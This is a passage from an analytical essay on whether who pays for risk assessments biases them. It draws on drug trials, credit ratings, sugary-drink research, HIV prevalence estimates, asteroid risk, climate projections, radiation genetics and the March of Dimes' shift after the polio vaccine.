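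Vom Saal was also a party to the dispute. He had worked on one of the 94 studies that found effects, and he and Hughes wrote their review to rebut a report that the American Plastics Council had paid for. Vom Saal and Hughes (2006) pointed out in *Bisphenol A* that the report had covered only 19 studies. Their count would be more convincing if people with no position on bisphenol A had sorted the studies without knowing who funded them, as in the mobile phone review.

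### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, last updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to have results that favoured the product, so if half of the other studies had favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

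Sponsored studies did as well as others on most of the usual measures of study quality and better on blinding. A reader who checked only those measures would miss whatever made the sponsored studies' results more favourable.

These figures mostly concern benefits. Cochrane had only four papers on harms, which matter more here. They gave a risk ratio of 1.37 with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been anywhere from somewhat less likely to much more likely than other studies to report reassuring results about harm.

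Companies may also get better results because they test better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, accounted for this by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its manufacturer was involved.

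Oostrom also found that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for them. A simple comparison of industry and independent trials therefore can't separate the effects of these choices from any effect of sponsorship on a given test.

Most of the remaining effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding unpublished trials shrank the effect. It was also smaller after medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing trial. Other rules and norms changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. If publication explains most of the effect, the published record would be biased even if every scientist who ran a trial measured and reported the results honestly, and an investigation of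 those scientists would find nothing wrong.

### When Standard and Poor's changed who paid

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to default, so rating companies are risk assessors. Investors used to pay for the ratings. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Borrowers want high ratings because safer-looking borrowers pay less interest, so the change gave S&P a reason to understate the risk of default.

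Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging borrowers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category.

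This is stronger evidence than a comparison of industry and public studies at one time, because those studies come from different scientists who use different methods and may have disagreed before anybody paid them. Here, the same agency rated bonds before and after 1974, so a long-standing difference between cautious and lenient agencies can't explain the rise. A change in the economy can't easily explain it either, because if bonds had become safer overall, both agencies should have raised their ratings and the gap between them should have stayed the same.

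S&P chose when to switch, so this was not strictly a *natural experiment*, in which an event outside the assessors' control changes the incentives of only some of them. Nor did anyone assign the fees at random, as in the trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat. If S&P had adopted a more lenient method in the same year for some other reason, the ratings would have looked much the same. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this problem. They found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, either because S&P could expect a larger fee or because the borrower had weaker credit and more to gain from a high rating.

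A rise in ratings could also be a correction. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined both agencies' changes and found that ratings paid for by borrowers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to ratings paid for by investors. More optimistic ratings from agencies that charged borrowers also predicted higher future profits for those borrowers. A borrower that has a contract with an agency may give it private information, so some bonds might have deserved the higher rating. This could fit the pattern that Jiang and colleagues found, since private information may be most useful when a borrower's credit is weak.

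Both papers find that ratings became more optimistic when borrowers began to pay for them, but their conclusions differ on whether this was a bias. Paying an assessor can affect access to evidence as well as incentives, so an employment effect need not make the estimates worse, as with the volcano observatory.

The favourable reading of the 1970s switch doesn't show that the arrangement works well everywhere. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over the inflated ratings they had given mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis.

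### Funders who gain when a study finds danger

In all these cases the sponsor wanted reassuring or favourable results. Some funders and researchers instead benefit when a study finds danger. A charity may need a frightening result for its next appeal, and a laboratory may need one for its next grant. Researchers have studied this incentive much less. *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* argues that bias in favour of industry is well established, while similar bias without industry ties is ignored.

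The best-known work on the subject is Mark Cope and David Allison's *White hat bias* (2010), which examined research on whether sugary drinks cause obesity and whether breastfeeding prevents it. Cope and Allison used the term "white hat bias" to mean distorting information to serve ends that people consider righteous. As Lusk explains in *Do Scientists Mislead?*, they chose two studies of sugary drinks that had each found both significant and non-significant effects on weight, then checked how later papers described them. More than two thirds of those papers exaggerated the evidence against the drinks.

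Those last figures come from *Top obesity researcher charges bias in beverage and breastfeeding articles*, a press statement by the American Beverage Association, the drinks industry's lobby. Allison has industry ties too. According to a later disclosure in *Incorrect statistical method in parallel-groups RCT led to unsubstantiated conclusions*, by Allison, Antoine and George, he or his university had accepted money from food companies. These ties are a reason to check the work, which is easy because anyone can read the two studies and the papers that cite them.

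Cope and Allison's evidence is more limited than the name "white hat bias" suggests. They tested how scientists described other people's results, not whether scientists distorted their own. They also didn't sort the papers by funder, so their evidence doesn't show a funding effect. The exaggeration might have come from careless reading, moral zeal or a wish to publish something striking.

*Source of bias in sugar-sweetened beverage research* (2018) compared studies on the same topic by funder and found that industry-related studies had 57 times the odds of concluding that the evidence of harm from sugary drinks was weak or absent. The confidence interval runs from 7 to 462, so the estimate is imprecise, but even 7 is a big difference. This result concerns the studies' conclusions, and it doesn't contradict Cope and Allison, because industry-related studies may play down a danger that other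 scientists exaggerate.

The mobile phone reviews also contain a hint of the opposite interest, in finding effects. Studies that named no funder were the most likely to report effects, with about three times the odds of publicly funded studies after adjustment for year. Van Nierop and colleagues suggested that scientists ran some of these as small pilot studies to attract money for larger ones, and therefore emphasised any effects they saw. But in the earlier review these studies also had the worst methods, and poor methods can produce false positives even when researchers have no motive to find effects.

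Evidence is scarce partly because of how researchers design funding-effect studies. They usually treat publicly funded studies as the baseline and measure how far industry-funded studies depart from it, so a bias in the public studies would show up as a larger bias in industry's. Huss and colleagues also left out one study because a company that sold radiation shields, and so would have profited from a danger, had paid for it. They considered including studies of disease in the general population, but practically all of those had public funding, which left no other group for comparison.

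Oostrom left out academic and government incentives because wanting large effects doesn't favour either of two competing drugs. In research on hazards, however, a scientist who needs a striking result to get published will usually do better by finding harm than by finding none, even without a political aim or a campaigning sponsor.

Some research also has sponsors with opposite interests. A Swedish group led by Lennart Hardell published studies linking mobile phones to tumours. *Mobile phones and head tumours* says the group had only public grants, but *Reply to Comment on Choi, Y.-J., et al* acknowledges that it had received money from both the telecommunications industry and pressure groups. The reply adds that the group's conclusions didn't suit the industry. A coder could count the same studies as independent after noticing only the public grants, as evidence against a funding effect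 after noticing the industry money, or as an example of funding biasing findings toward alarm after noticing the pressure groups' money.

### Which group is closer to the truth

A funding effect, like the earlier gap between insiders and outsiders, could arise from selection, with each laboratory reporting what it would have reported under any funder. A chemical company could pick laboratories that already doubt the danger, and a public agency could pick ones that already believe in it. Huss and colleagues raised this possibility, writing that if public agencies or charities tend to fund researchers with an environmentalist agenda, the studies they fund may overestimate the effects of phones.

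The history of phone research is a good reason not to assume that the publicly funded studies were right. In the first review, 64% of them reported an effect in the abstract. Among the newer ones, 27% did, which is lower than the 33% of industry studies that did in the earlier period. Van Nierop and colleagues thought better equipment might explain the overall decline, for instance by preventing volunteers from hearing or feeling when the phone was on. If so, many of the earlier reported effects were false, regardless of who paid for the studies.

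That would not make the early industry studies sound. The typical experiment in the first review had only 20 participants, few enough to miss a small effect. A study can correctly report no danger even if its method would have missed one.

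## Hazard estimates followed over decades: HIV, asteroids, climate and radiation

Sorting studies by funder can reveal a gap between two groups, but not whether either group's estimates have drifted. To see drift, we need estimates of one hazard from many years, and preferably a better, later measurement to check them against. HIV, asteroids, climate change and radiation all have some of both.

### HIV before and after household surveys

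UNAIDS, the United Nations programme that coordinates work against AIDS, publishes the standard estimate of how many people have HIV. It also campaigns for money to fight the disease, so a high count helps its cause. Mahy, Brown and colleagues, most of whom had helped to set up the UNAIDS estimates, describe the early method in *Producing HIV estimates* (2017). A small group in Geneva extrapolated from small, unrepresentative studies and filled gaps in some countries with data from others. The results were then used in global advocacy campaigns.

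In 2006 UNAIDS and the World Health Organization (WHO) put the number of people with HIV at 39.5 million. In 2007, as Ghys, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Improved data, methods and tools for the 2007 HIV and AIDS estimates*, report, they cut it to 33.2 million. The table compares the figures UNAIDS published at the time with later ones for the same place:

| Place and year | Estimate at the time | Later estimate |
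| --- | --- | --- |
| World, 2001 | 40 million | 30 million (2016 models) |
| World, 2006 | 39.5 million | 32.7 million (2007 method) |
| World, 2007 | 33.2 million | probably 32.5 million or less (2026 series) |
| India, 2005 | 5.7 million | 2.5 million (for 2006) |

The 2006 row is the best measure of the correction because both estimates are for the same year. Aidsmap's *UNAIDS reduces estimate of global HIV prevalence to 33 million* reports that UNAIDS got the 32.7 million figure by applying its new method to the 2006 data. The cut was therefore 6.8 million, or 17%, and India accounted for about half of it.

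The 2026 figure for 2007 is inferred from UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026), which estimates that 32.5 million people were living with HIV in 2010. It also estimates that AIDS deaths peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, and that new infections peaked in 1994 and had fallen to 2.1 million by 2010. New infections therefore probably exceeded deaths between 2007 and 2010, so the total should have been no higher in 2007 than in 2010. If so, the old figure of 39.5 million was at least 7 million too high, and the corrected one was close.

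Before UNAIDS cut its estimates, James Chin, an epidemiologist who had worked in WHO's AIDS programme, had accused it of inflating them. Fitzpatrick (2008), in *AIDS epidemic?*, quotes Chin's allegation, in his book, that the estimates were "cooked" or made up. Chin thought the figures for sub-Saharan Africa and the Caribbean were about 50% too high. Fitzpatrick was a sympathetic reviewer, having argued since 1987 that the danger of AIDS to the general population in Britain was exaggerated.

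Five months before the cut, UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) denied that "political or fundraising agendas" influenced the data. It noted that outside experts reviewed the methods and said UNAIDS expected further adjustments as new data came in. After the cut, Chin said the figure was still too high. Paul DeLay, who ran monitoring at UNAIDS, called the idea of exaggeration "absurd" and said rigging the numbers would be technically impossible, according to KFF Health News' *UNAIDS/WHO Lower Global HIV/AIDS Estimates*.

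DeLay had a point about rigging. From 2003, UNAIDS trained teams in 131 countries to produce their own estimates, so rigging the figures would have required many health ministries to take part. But even without rigging, the estimates could all be wrong in the same direction if every team used data with the same bias.

Most of the HIV data came from clinics for pregnant women. Pregnant women have all had sex recently, which isn't true of all adults, and the clinics were more often in cities, where HIV is more common. Some countries had also chosen their first clinics because they knew of cases nearby. In *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic surveillance*, Gouws, Mishra and Fowler (2008) compared the clinic figures for 26 countries with surveys that tested people in randomly chosen households. They concluded that countries without a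 survey should multiply their clinic figures by about 0.8.

Estimates based on clinic data were not always too high. In the rural Central African Republic, they put the share of adults with HIV at 15.4%, against 4.7% in the household survey, but in rural Uganda the clinic figure was 4.3% and the survey figure 5.7%. Household surveys can also miss cases among people who refuse the test or live in barracks or brothels. Gouws and colleagues cite research that found these omissions made little difference in countries where HIV had spread through the general population.

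Multiplying the whole 39.5 million by 0.8 gives 31.6 million, close to the 32.7 million UNAIDS reached. This is only a rough check, because UNAIDS had already adjusted some countries to their surveys, and India wasn't one of the 26. Still, the known bias in the clinic data is about the right size to explain the correction without dishonesty.

UNAIDS also cut its estimate of new infections per year by 40%, to 2.5 million. Part of this cut came from research that raised the assumed survival time with untreated HIV from 9 years to 11. In a stable epidemic, the number of new infections each year is roughly the number of people infected divided by how many years they survive. The old figures give 39.5 million ÷ 9, or 4.4 million a year, and the new ones give 33.2 million ÷ 11, or 3.0 million. This is a 31% fall, so the corrections to the number of people infected and to survival time together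 explain most of the 40%.

India's correction was the largest. *Patterns and Distribution of HIV among Adult Men and Women in India* attributes it mainly to the first national household survey that included HIV tests. The survey tested more than 100,000 people, according to amfAR, an AIDS research charity. Before the correction, in December 2006, *Is the HIV burden in India being overestimated?* reported that the official method had overstated the number of cases in one southern district by a factor of two or three.

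KFF Health News' *Books Accuse UNAIDS of Inflating HIV Prevalence Estimates To Increase Donor Funding* quotes a milder accusation from Chin, who wrote in an email that there was a fine line between lying and using the upper range of estimates based on poor data. For India, at least, UNAIDS didn't use the upper end of its own range, since its estimate of 5.7 million was near the middle of 3.4 to 9.4 million. But the whole range was too high, as the new estimate was 2.5 million. The new world total was also below the old range, which began at 34.1 million.

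Nobody has produced evidence that UNAIDS held a correction back, though an interest in high figures could still have slowed it. People who like a high figure may be slow to check whether pregnant women are representative, and household surveys with HIV tests had been available for some African countries since 2001. UNAIDS did publish the cut, which is a *statement against interest*, a finding that goes against the interests of the body that publishes it. Some campaigners feared at the time that the lower figure would lead donors to give less.

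### What an insider said about the HIV figures

Elizabeth Pisani, an epidemiologist who did paid work for UNAIDS, rejects Chin's charge but admits that she and her colleagues consciously presented the figures "in their worst light" to alarm the public and get more money for prevention, according to *Nasty to be nice* (2008), a critical review of her book in the Mail & Guardian. She calls this "beating up" the numbers, as a journalist might beat up a dull story, and distinguishes it from making them up. She writes that by 1998 they knew HIV wouldn't rage through the general population in most of the world.

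Pisani had been a journalist herself. In an excerpt from VPM's *The Wisdom of Whores* (2008), she says that of the technical skills she sold to UNAIDS and other agencies, the most in demand was writing plain English quickly. If she is right, most of the exaggeration entered after the epidemiologists had finished their estimates, so an audit of the estimates would have missed it. Her confession helped to sell a book, but it deserves some weight because it makes her look bad.

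Chin's charge about forecasts holds up better than his charge about fraud. He argued that UNAIDS was exaggerating the chance of large heterosexual epidemics in Asia. In its reply, UNAIDS still called for strong programmes there but conceded that HIV levels in the general population of Asian countries had "remained contained".

A lower count also didn't necessarily mean less money. The Global Fund (2007), which pays for much of the treatment in poor countries, announced that the lower count would not change its estimate that it needed $12 billion to $18 billion for 2008 to 2010. A falling count can also help fundraising. Chin himself complained that an exaggerated early estimate lets officials claim credit when the figure comes down. When UNAIDS announced the cut, its director, Peter Piot, said that the world was beginning to see "a return on investment", although most of the drop from the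 previous year's figures came from better methods.

The estimated number of people living with HIV has since risen again, to 41.0 million in 2025, because of better access to treatment rather than drift. The number of people taking drugs that keep them alive has grown from 7.6 million to 32.1 million. Between 2010 and 2025, new infections fell by 42% and AIDS deaths by 57%. UNAIDS can truthfully report either that more people than ever have HIV or that fewer people are catching it than at any time in decades, and its choice will affect how donors respond.

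UNAIDS still revises its estimates of past HIV infections. The June 2026 version of *Global HIV statistics* put the number of people who had ever acquired HIV at 83.5 million, and the July version put it at 92.0 million. The estimate of people currently living with HIV, which matters more for budgets, barely changed, from 40.9 to 41.0 million, so the revision is weak evidence that UNAIDS was responding to the recent 18% fall in international funding.

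### Asteroids

Astronomers who study asteroid impacts have an interest in making them look dangerous, because the danger is the main argument for building telescopes to search for asteroids. But their estimates of the death toll have fallen.

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison put the chance that an American would die in an impact at about 1 in 20,000. According to *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004), the worldwide risk was perhaps 3,000 deaths a year. That figure is an average over a very long time. In almost every year nobody dies, but an asteroid two or three kilometres across could kill billions of people, and such impacts account for most of the average.

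By 2004 the estimate had fallen from 3,000 deaths a year to about 1,090, because researchers had come to think that there were fewer asteroids more than a kilometre across and that it would take a larger one to cause a global disaster. That figure made no allowance for searching. Chapman expected the estimate to fall to 155 once astronomers had completed a survey called Spaceguard.

The fall from 1,090 to 155 came from finding the asteroids. Discovering an asteroid doesn't change whether it will hit the Earth this century, but astronomers have to count it as a possible impact until they know its orbit. Once they have calculated that it will miss, they can take it off the list. Spaceguard's goal was to find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre. Chapman put deaths from global disasters after the survey at 88 a year, about a tenth of the earlier figure.

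*Harris on Terrorism and Asteroid Risks* used the same NASA study as Chapman but estimated 1,300 deaths a year. Most of the difference probably comes from tsunamis. The study had counted everyone in the flooded area, and Chapman divided that number by ten because most people in the path of a tsunami have historically survived. Harris converted his estimate to a lifetime risk of about 1 in 60,000. After allowing for the asteroids already found, he lowered this to roughly 1 in 100,000, about the same as his figure for international terrorism.

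Estimates of how often asteroids hit the Earth have been steadier than estimates of how many people they kill. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, collected estimates for asteroids more than about 140 metres across, which could devastate a region. The rates they list work out as follows:

| Year of estimate | Average time between impacts |
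| --- | --- |
| 1941 (size not specified) | 100,000 years |
| 1958 | 22,000 years |
| 1993 | 10,000 years |
| 1997 | 2,000 years |
| 2018 | 100,000 years |
| 2021 | 25,000 years |
| 2024 | 25,000 years |
| 2025 | 11,000 years |

Nugent and colleagues calculated the 2025 estimate themselves by simulating the orbits of five million asteroids for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which gives each asteroid a 4-in-a-billion chance of impact per year. They multiplied that chance by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids. The result is rough, because one more or one fewer hit would have changed it by a third.

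The estimates in the table show no upward trend. The 1958 figure, which predates any budget for planetary defense, is almost the same as those from 2021 and 2024. The most alarming figure is from 1997, three years after a comet hit Jupiter and one year before NASA formally committed to Spaceguard. That figure could reflect an effect of funding, but a single estimate is weak evidence.

Over the same period, NASA's spending on the asteroid hazard rose. Chapman described it in 2004 as a few million dollars a year. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's budget had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million, and by 2019 it was about $150 million, including a mission to test whether a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course. The budget grew more than thirtyfold after the estimated death toll had fallen, though an agency trying to maximise its budget would have had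 a reason to keep the old figure of 3,000.

With most of the big asteroids found, smaller ones made up nearly half of the remaining risk, so astronomers had a new danger to work on and didn't need to exaggerate the old one. In 2003 a NASA team recommended a search for 90% of the dangerous asteroids more than 140 metres across, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million. Congress later ordered NASA to find 90% by 2020, but by mid-2023 astronomers had found only about 46%. This resembles goal succession, though the new target was a real part of the hazard. Chapman mentions that the team based its case on property damage rather than deaths, which gives more weight to tsunamis. Counting property damage is normal in a cost–benefit analysis, but here too the choice of measure affected how worthwhile the next project looked.

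Presentation also matters more than any change in the estimates. Nugent and colleagues point out that an asteroid of this size is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. At their rate, the chance of an impact somewhere on Earth during a 71-year lifetime is about 1 in 155, while Harris put a person's chance of being killed by an asteroid at 1 in 100,000. Both can be right, because many impacts would happen far out at sea and kill few people or nobody. Nugent and colleagues say clearly that they are comparing an event anywhere on the planet with accidents to individuals, but a reader who sees only the lightning comparison could easily think asteroids kill more people than lightning does.

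Warnings about a particular asteroid are easier to check. In January 2004 some experts believed for a few hours that a 30-metre asteroid had a 10% to 25% chance of hitting the northern hemisphere within days, and they considered telling the public. An amateur astronomer's observations then ruled out an imminent impact.

### Climate

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate researchers tend to understate global warming, although critics have often accused them of exaggerating it to get attention and grants. They compared outcomes with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

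The IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. In 2007, Arctic summer ice shrank below the IPCC's worst-case projection. The IPCC's projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost would release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere.

Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists admire restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They may also fear that critics will call them alarmist. As in the reputational models discussed earlier, assessors would then have a professional reason to stay close to a moderate view, even if alarm would bring their field more money.

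The first IPCC report, from 1990, doesn't fit this pattern. It projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions continued as usual, but observed warming has been closer to 0.2°C. It also projected too much sea-level rise. Scientists in Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence* attribute the warming overestimate partly to emissions that were slightly lower than the report assumed, and partly to models that left out the cooling effect of airborne particles. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge the 1990 overestimate but consider such cases less common than underestimates.

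Their evidence is also less independent than it looks. They attribute a 2007 comparison by Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues and a 2009 review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, to different groups, but Rahmstorf belonged to both. They do say that the data overlap.

A more basic objection is that the low projections may have come from ignorance, not caution. Alexis Berg, a scientist writing for Science Feedback, says that researchers knew very little about the ice sheets when they made the early projections. Before the 1990s they had no satellite observations of all of Antarctica. A model that leaves out a way for ice to reach the sea will underestimate sea-level rise however cautious its builders are. To show that caution lowered the projections, we would need to know what the scientists privately expected, for example from an anonymous survey at the time of each report. Brysse and colleagues would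 have a much stronger case if those private forecasts were higher than the published ones.

Temperature provides a better test, because there are many old projections to check. Hausfather and colleagues (2020) examined 17 published between 1970 and 2007, and ten were consistent with the warming that followed. A projection can also miss because the modelers guessed future emissions wrongly, even if they understood the climate well. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences. On that measure, 14 of the 17 matched what happened.

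The IPCC's clearest overestimate of warming was in its first report. If a need for funding had gradually pushed the projections up, the later ones should have overshot by more. Berg adds that the central estimate of how much the planet warms in response to carbon dioxide has hardly changed since 1979. This is good evidence against drift in the temperature projections, but not against drift in estimates of impacts that are harder to model.

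Individual scientists may still have dramatised the results for the public. Critics often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider as writing that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage he described a conflict between being honest and getting media coverage, and hoped scientists could be both honest and effective. He was warning about the same temptation that Pisani says she gave in to in AIDS work.

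### Radiation

In the 1950s many geneticists warned that radiation would harm the descendants of people exposed to it. Edward Calabrese, an American toxicologist, has argued in many papers that they overstated this harm, partly to win money for genetics research. He is criticizing the origins of the linear no-threshold model, which regulators still use. The model assumes that harm is proportional to dose down to zero, so no dose is completely safe.

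As evidence of a motive, Calabrese relies on letters that the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Milislav Demerec exchanged in 1957. The letters include an admission that they would stretch a point for the sake of genetics research, a remark that the public scare might bring in money, and a warning not to stretch the point too far. They show that geneticists had noticed that public fear could bring in money, but not that anyone changed an estimate to get it. They also date from the year after a National Academy of Sciences panel published the risk estimates that Calabrese objects to.

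Calabrese also attacks the science behind the model. In *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri*, Raman and Jha (2026) defend one of the experiments he criticises. Around 1939 Ray-Chaudhuri, a student of the geneticist Hermann Muller, irradiated fruit flies at very different rates. The number of mutations depended on the total dose, not the rate. This suggested that flies didn't repair the damage between small doses, so even tiny doses would add up.

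Calabrese objects that Ray-Chaudhuri controlled the temperature poorly and pooled results from two strains of fly. Raman and Jha reply that he ran the experiment eight times with consistent results, and reported its difficulties openly. Raman works in the department that Ray-Chaudhuri once led. The reply is angry in places, and he and Jha compare Calabrese's campaign to Soviet pseudoscience. Calabrese has interests to declare too, since his papers acknowledge support from the US Air Force and ExxonMobil's foundation.

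Even if the experiment was sound, it couldn't settle what happens at low doses. The smallest total dose was 400 roentgens (an old unit of radiation), which would kill about half of the people who received it all at once and weren't treated. Most public exposures are thousands of times smaller.

Goldstein and Stawkowski (2026) make the opposite accusation in *Of Epistemes and Insects*, arguing that research on fruit flies led scientists to play down radiation's harm. Dobzhansky and his colleagues studied whether whole populations of flies recovered from mutations, and fruit flies are unusually hardy. Goldstein and Stawkowski think this made it easier to dismiss later reports of damage, such as those on butterflies near Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant after its 2011 accident.

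The Atomic Energy Commission, the American agency that built nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power, paid for much of the research in Dobzhansky's field. Geneticists writing to please the agency would have made radiation look safer. Calabrese's accusation is true only if they expected more money from frightening the public, even though a major funder had reason to want the public calm. Both incentives existed, so the only way to learn which one mattered, if either did, is to compare the estimates with what happened to people.

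Geneticists often express hereditary risk as a doubling dose, the dose that would cause as many new mutations as arise naturally in each generation. A higher doubling dose means that radiation is less dangerous. In 1956 the Academy's panel thought the human figure was probably between 30 and 80 roentgens, based mostly on animal experiments. In 1990 James Neel and colleagues used data on the children of survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan to estimate the equivalent of about 170 to 220 roentgens for a sudden dose, and more for a slow one. So the 1956 panel probably overstated the danger by a factor of between two and seven.

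More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2021, Meredith Yeager and colleagues reported no unusual number of new mutations in the genomes of 130 children whose parents had been exposed to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. With only 130 children, they could have missed a small effect.

Calabrese can therefore claim to be right about the direction of the error, but the human data don't support his explanation of it. The panel had to extrapolate from flies and mice because there was still little human evidence. Neel, one of the scientists Calabrese accuses, served on that panel and depended on the same kind of research money as the others, yet he later published evidence that the danger was smaller.

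### Whether money or measurement explains the changes

| Estimate | How it changed | What the assessors had learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People living with HIV in 2006 | Fell 17% | Household surveys replaced or adjusted clinic data |
| Deaths from asteroids | Fell from about 3,000 a year to 155 expected after the survey | Most large asteroids will miss |
| Frequency of asteroid impacts | No clear trend since 1958 | Better counts roughly confirmed the old ones |
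| Future warming | Fell slightly after 1990, then steady | Airborne particles cool the climate |
| Future sea-level rise | Rose in later IPCC reports | Ice sheets lose ice faster than the models had assumed |
| Hereditary harm from radiation | Fell by a factor of two to seven | Survivors' children showed little damage |

New measurements explain these changes better than funding does. Each large correction followed new data, and the organisations or scientists who made it usually had the same interests as before. They corrected both overestimates and underestimates.

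The early errors were more often too high than too low, as critics of hazard funding would expect. But there is also an innocent explanation, which is that people tend to begin studying a hazard where it is worst. Health officials put their first HIV clinics where they already knew of cases, and geneticists gave flies enormous doses of radiation because small ones would have produced too few mutations to count. Anyone who generalises from the worst cases will overestimate the average, whether or not they want funding. These overestimates shrank when better data arrived, as we should expect if they were honest mistakes but not if they were meant to protect budgets.

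Money's influence is easier to see in how people presented the estimates and in which hazard they proposed to tackle next. Pisani's account of the AIDS figures is the most direct evidence, because she says what she did and why.

These histories are also a favourable sample, because each estimate could eventually be checked against HIV tests in random households, asteroid tracking, temperature readings or examinations of survivors' children. An inflated estimate that nobody can check would never appear in a list of corrected ones.

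## What agencies did after their elimination targets were met or missed

An agency whose hazard has nearly gone is a good test of the earlier prediction that exaggeration grows as a danger fades. An agency can survive past that point by moving on to another disease, so its survival doesn't prove that it exaggerated, although critics often treat it as proof. An agency can also exaggerate and still lose its funding. In each case we therefore need to know separately whether the agency kept its funding, changed its purpose, or overstated the original hazard.

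Most of the good cases are campaigns to eliminate or eradicate a disease. Elimination means ending the disease in one region or cutting it below a set level there, and eradication means ending it worldwide.

### How often government agencies close

Two well-known studies of American federal agencies seem to contradict each other. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that of 175 organisations that existed in 1923, 148 (85%) still existed in 1973, a closure rate of about one in 300 per year. David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the agencies created since 1946 had closed by 1997.

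Much of the disagreement between Kaufman and Lewis comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, most of which had outlived their risky early years. His method also missed any that opened and closed between his two dates. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, including the short-lived ones.

Two accurate studies of the same government can find very different closure rates if they sample its agencies differently. Suppose a government creates ten agencies every year, of which five close after four years and five never close. After fifty years it has 270 agencies, and only 20 of them are temporary. A study that follows those 270 for another fifty years will find that 7% of them close, while a study that looks back at all 500 agencies created in the first fifty years will find that 46% have already closed.

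Kaufman also studied mostly agencies inside the cabinet departments, while Lewis included independent agencies. An established hazard agency is probably more like the agencies in Kaufman's sample than those in Lewis's, so its survival is weak evidence that it did anything unusual to survive. Neither study recorded whether the problem an agency dealt with had gone away. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes of closure, which suggests that many agencies closed because new politicians disliked them, not because they had finished their work.

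### The March of Dimes after the polio vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, which crippled thousands of Americans, mostly children, in summer outbreaks. People knew it as the March of Dimes, the name of its fundraising campaign, which collected small gifts from tens of millions of donors. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) draws on the foundation's archives to trace what it did once it had a vaccine.

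When Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine with the foundation's money in 1951, its president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors and said "my automobile is going to be declared obsolete". He put a colleague, Melvin Glasser, "in charge of worrying" about the future.

In 1954 the foundation had Gallup survey 2,000 people about which other health problems they might support. Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people in every region and class, because the organisation relied on small donations from everywhere. He also looked for problems that other national agencies were neglecting, and found 16.

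The leaders decided against working on the health of the elderly, though Glasser considered it a huge concern. O'Connor thought the public would see it as welfare and the chapters wouldn't be interested. They also worried that the stigma of mental illness would make it hard to raise money for research. They settled on arthritis and birth defects, which crippled children as polio did, and O'Connor announced the expanded programme in July 1958.

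This change of purpose was a case of goal succession. The best-known study of goal succession is *The Volunteers* (1957), for which David Sills used the Columbia interviews. According to e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio*, Sills wanted to know what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. He found that many volunteers already saw the foundation as more than a polio charity and expected it to find a new goal. It did, although its leaders had been planning one for years.

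An organisation can survive through goal succession without exaggerating the old hazard, and the foundation seems to have done so. It supported the 1954 trial of Salk's vaccine, which according to the March of Dimes involved 1.8 million schoolchildren, even though O'Connor had known since 1951 what success would do to his organisation. Baghdady and Maddock report no attempt to exaggerate the threat of polio afterwards. Their history is based on the foundation's own archives and might have missed such an attempt, but donors would have been hard to convince because they could see that polio was no longer spreading.

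The new purpose did not protect the foundation's income at first. Donations fell for ten years from a peak of more than $64 million in 1954. By 1959 the chapters in half of the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for that care, but he ended the payments in 1960, and many volunteers left. He observed that income had fallen along with polio. The foundation's income did depend on the hazard, as critics of hazard funding would expect, but its leaders still helped to end polio.

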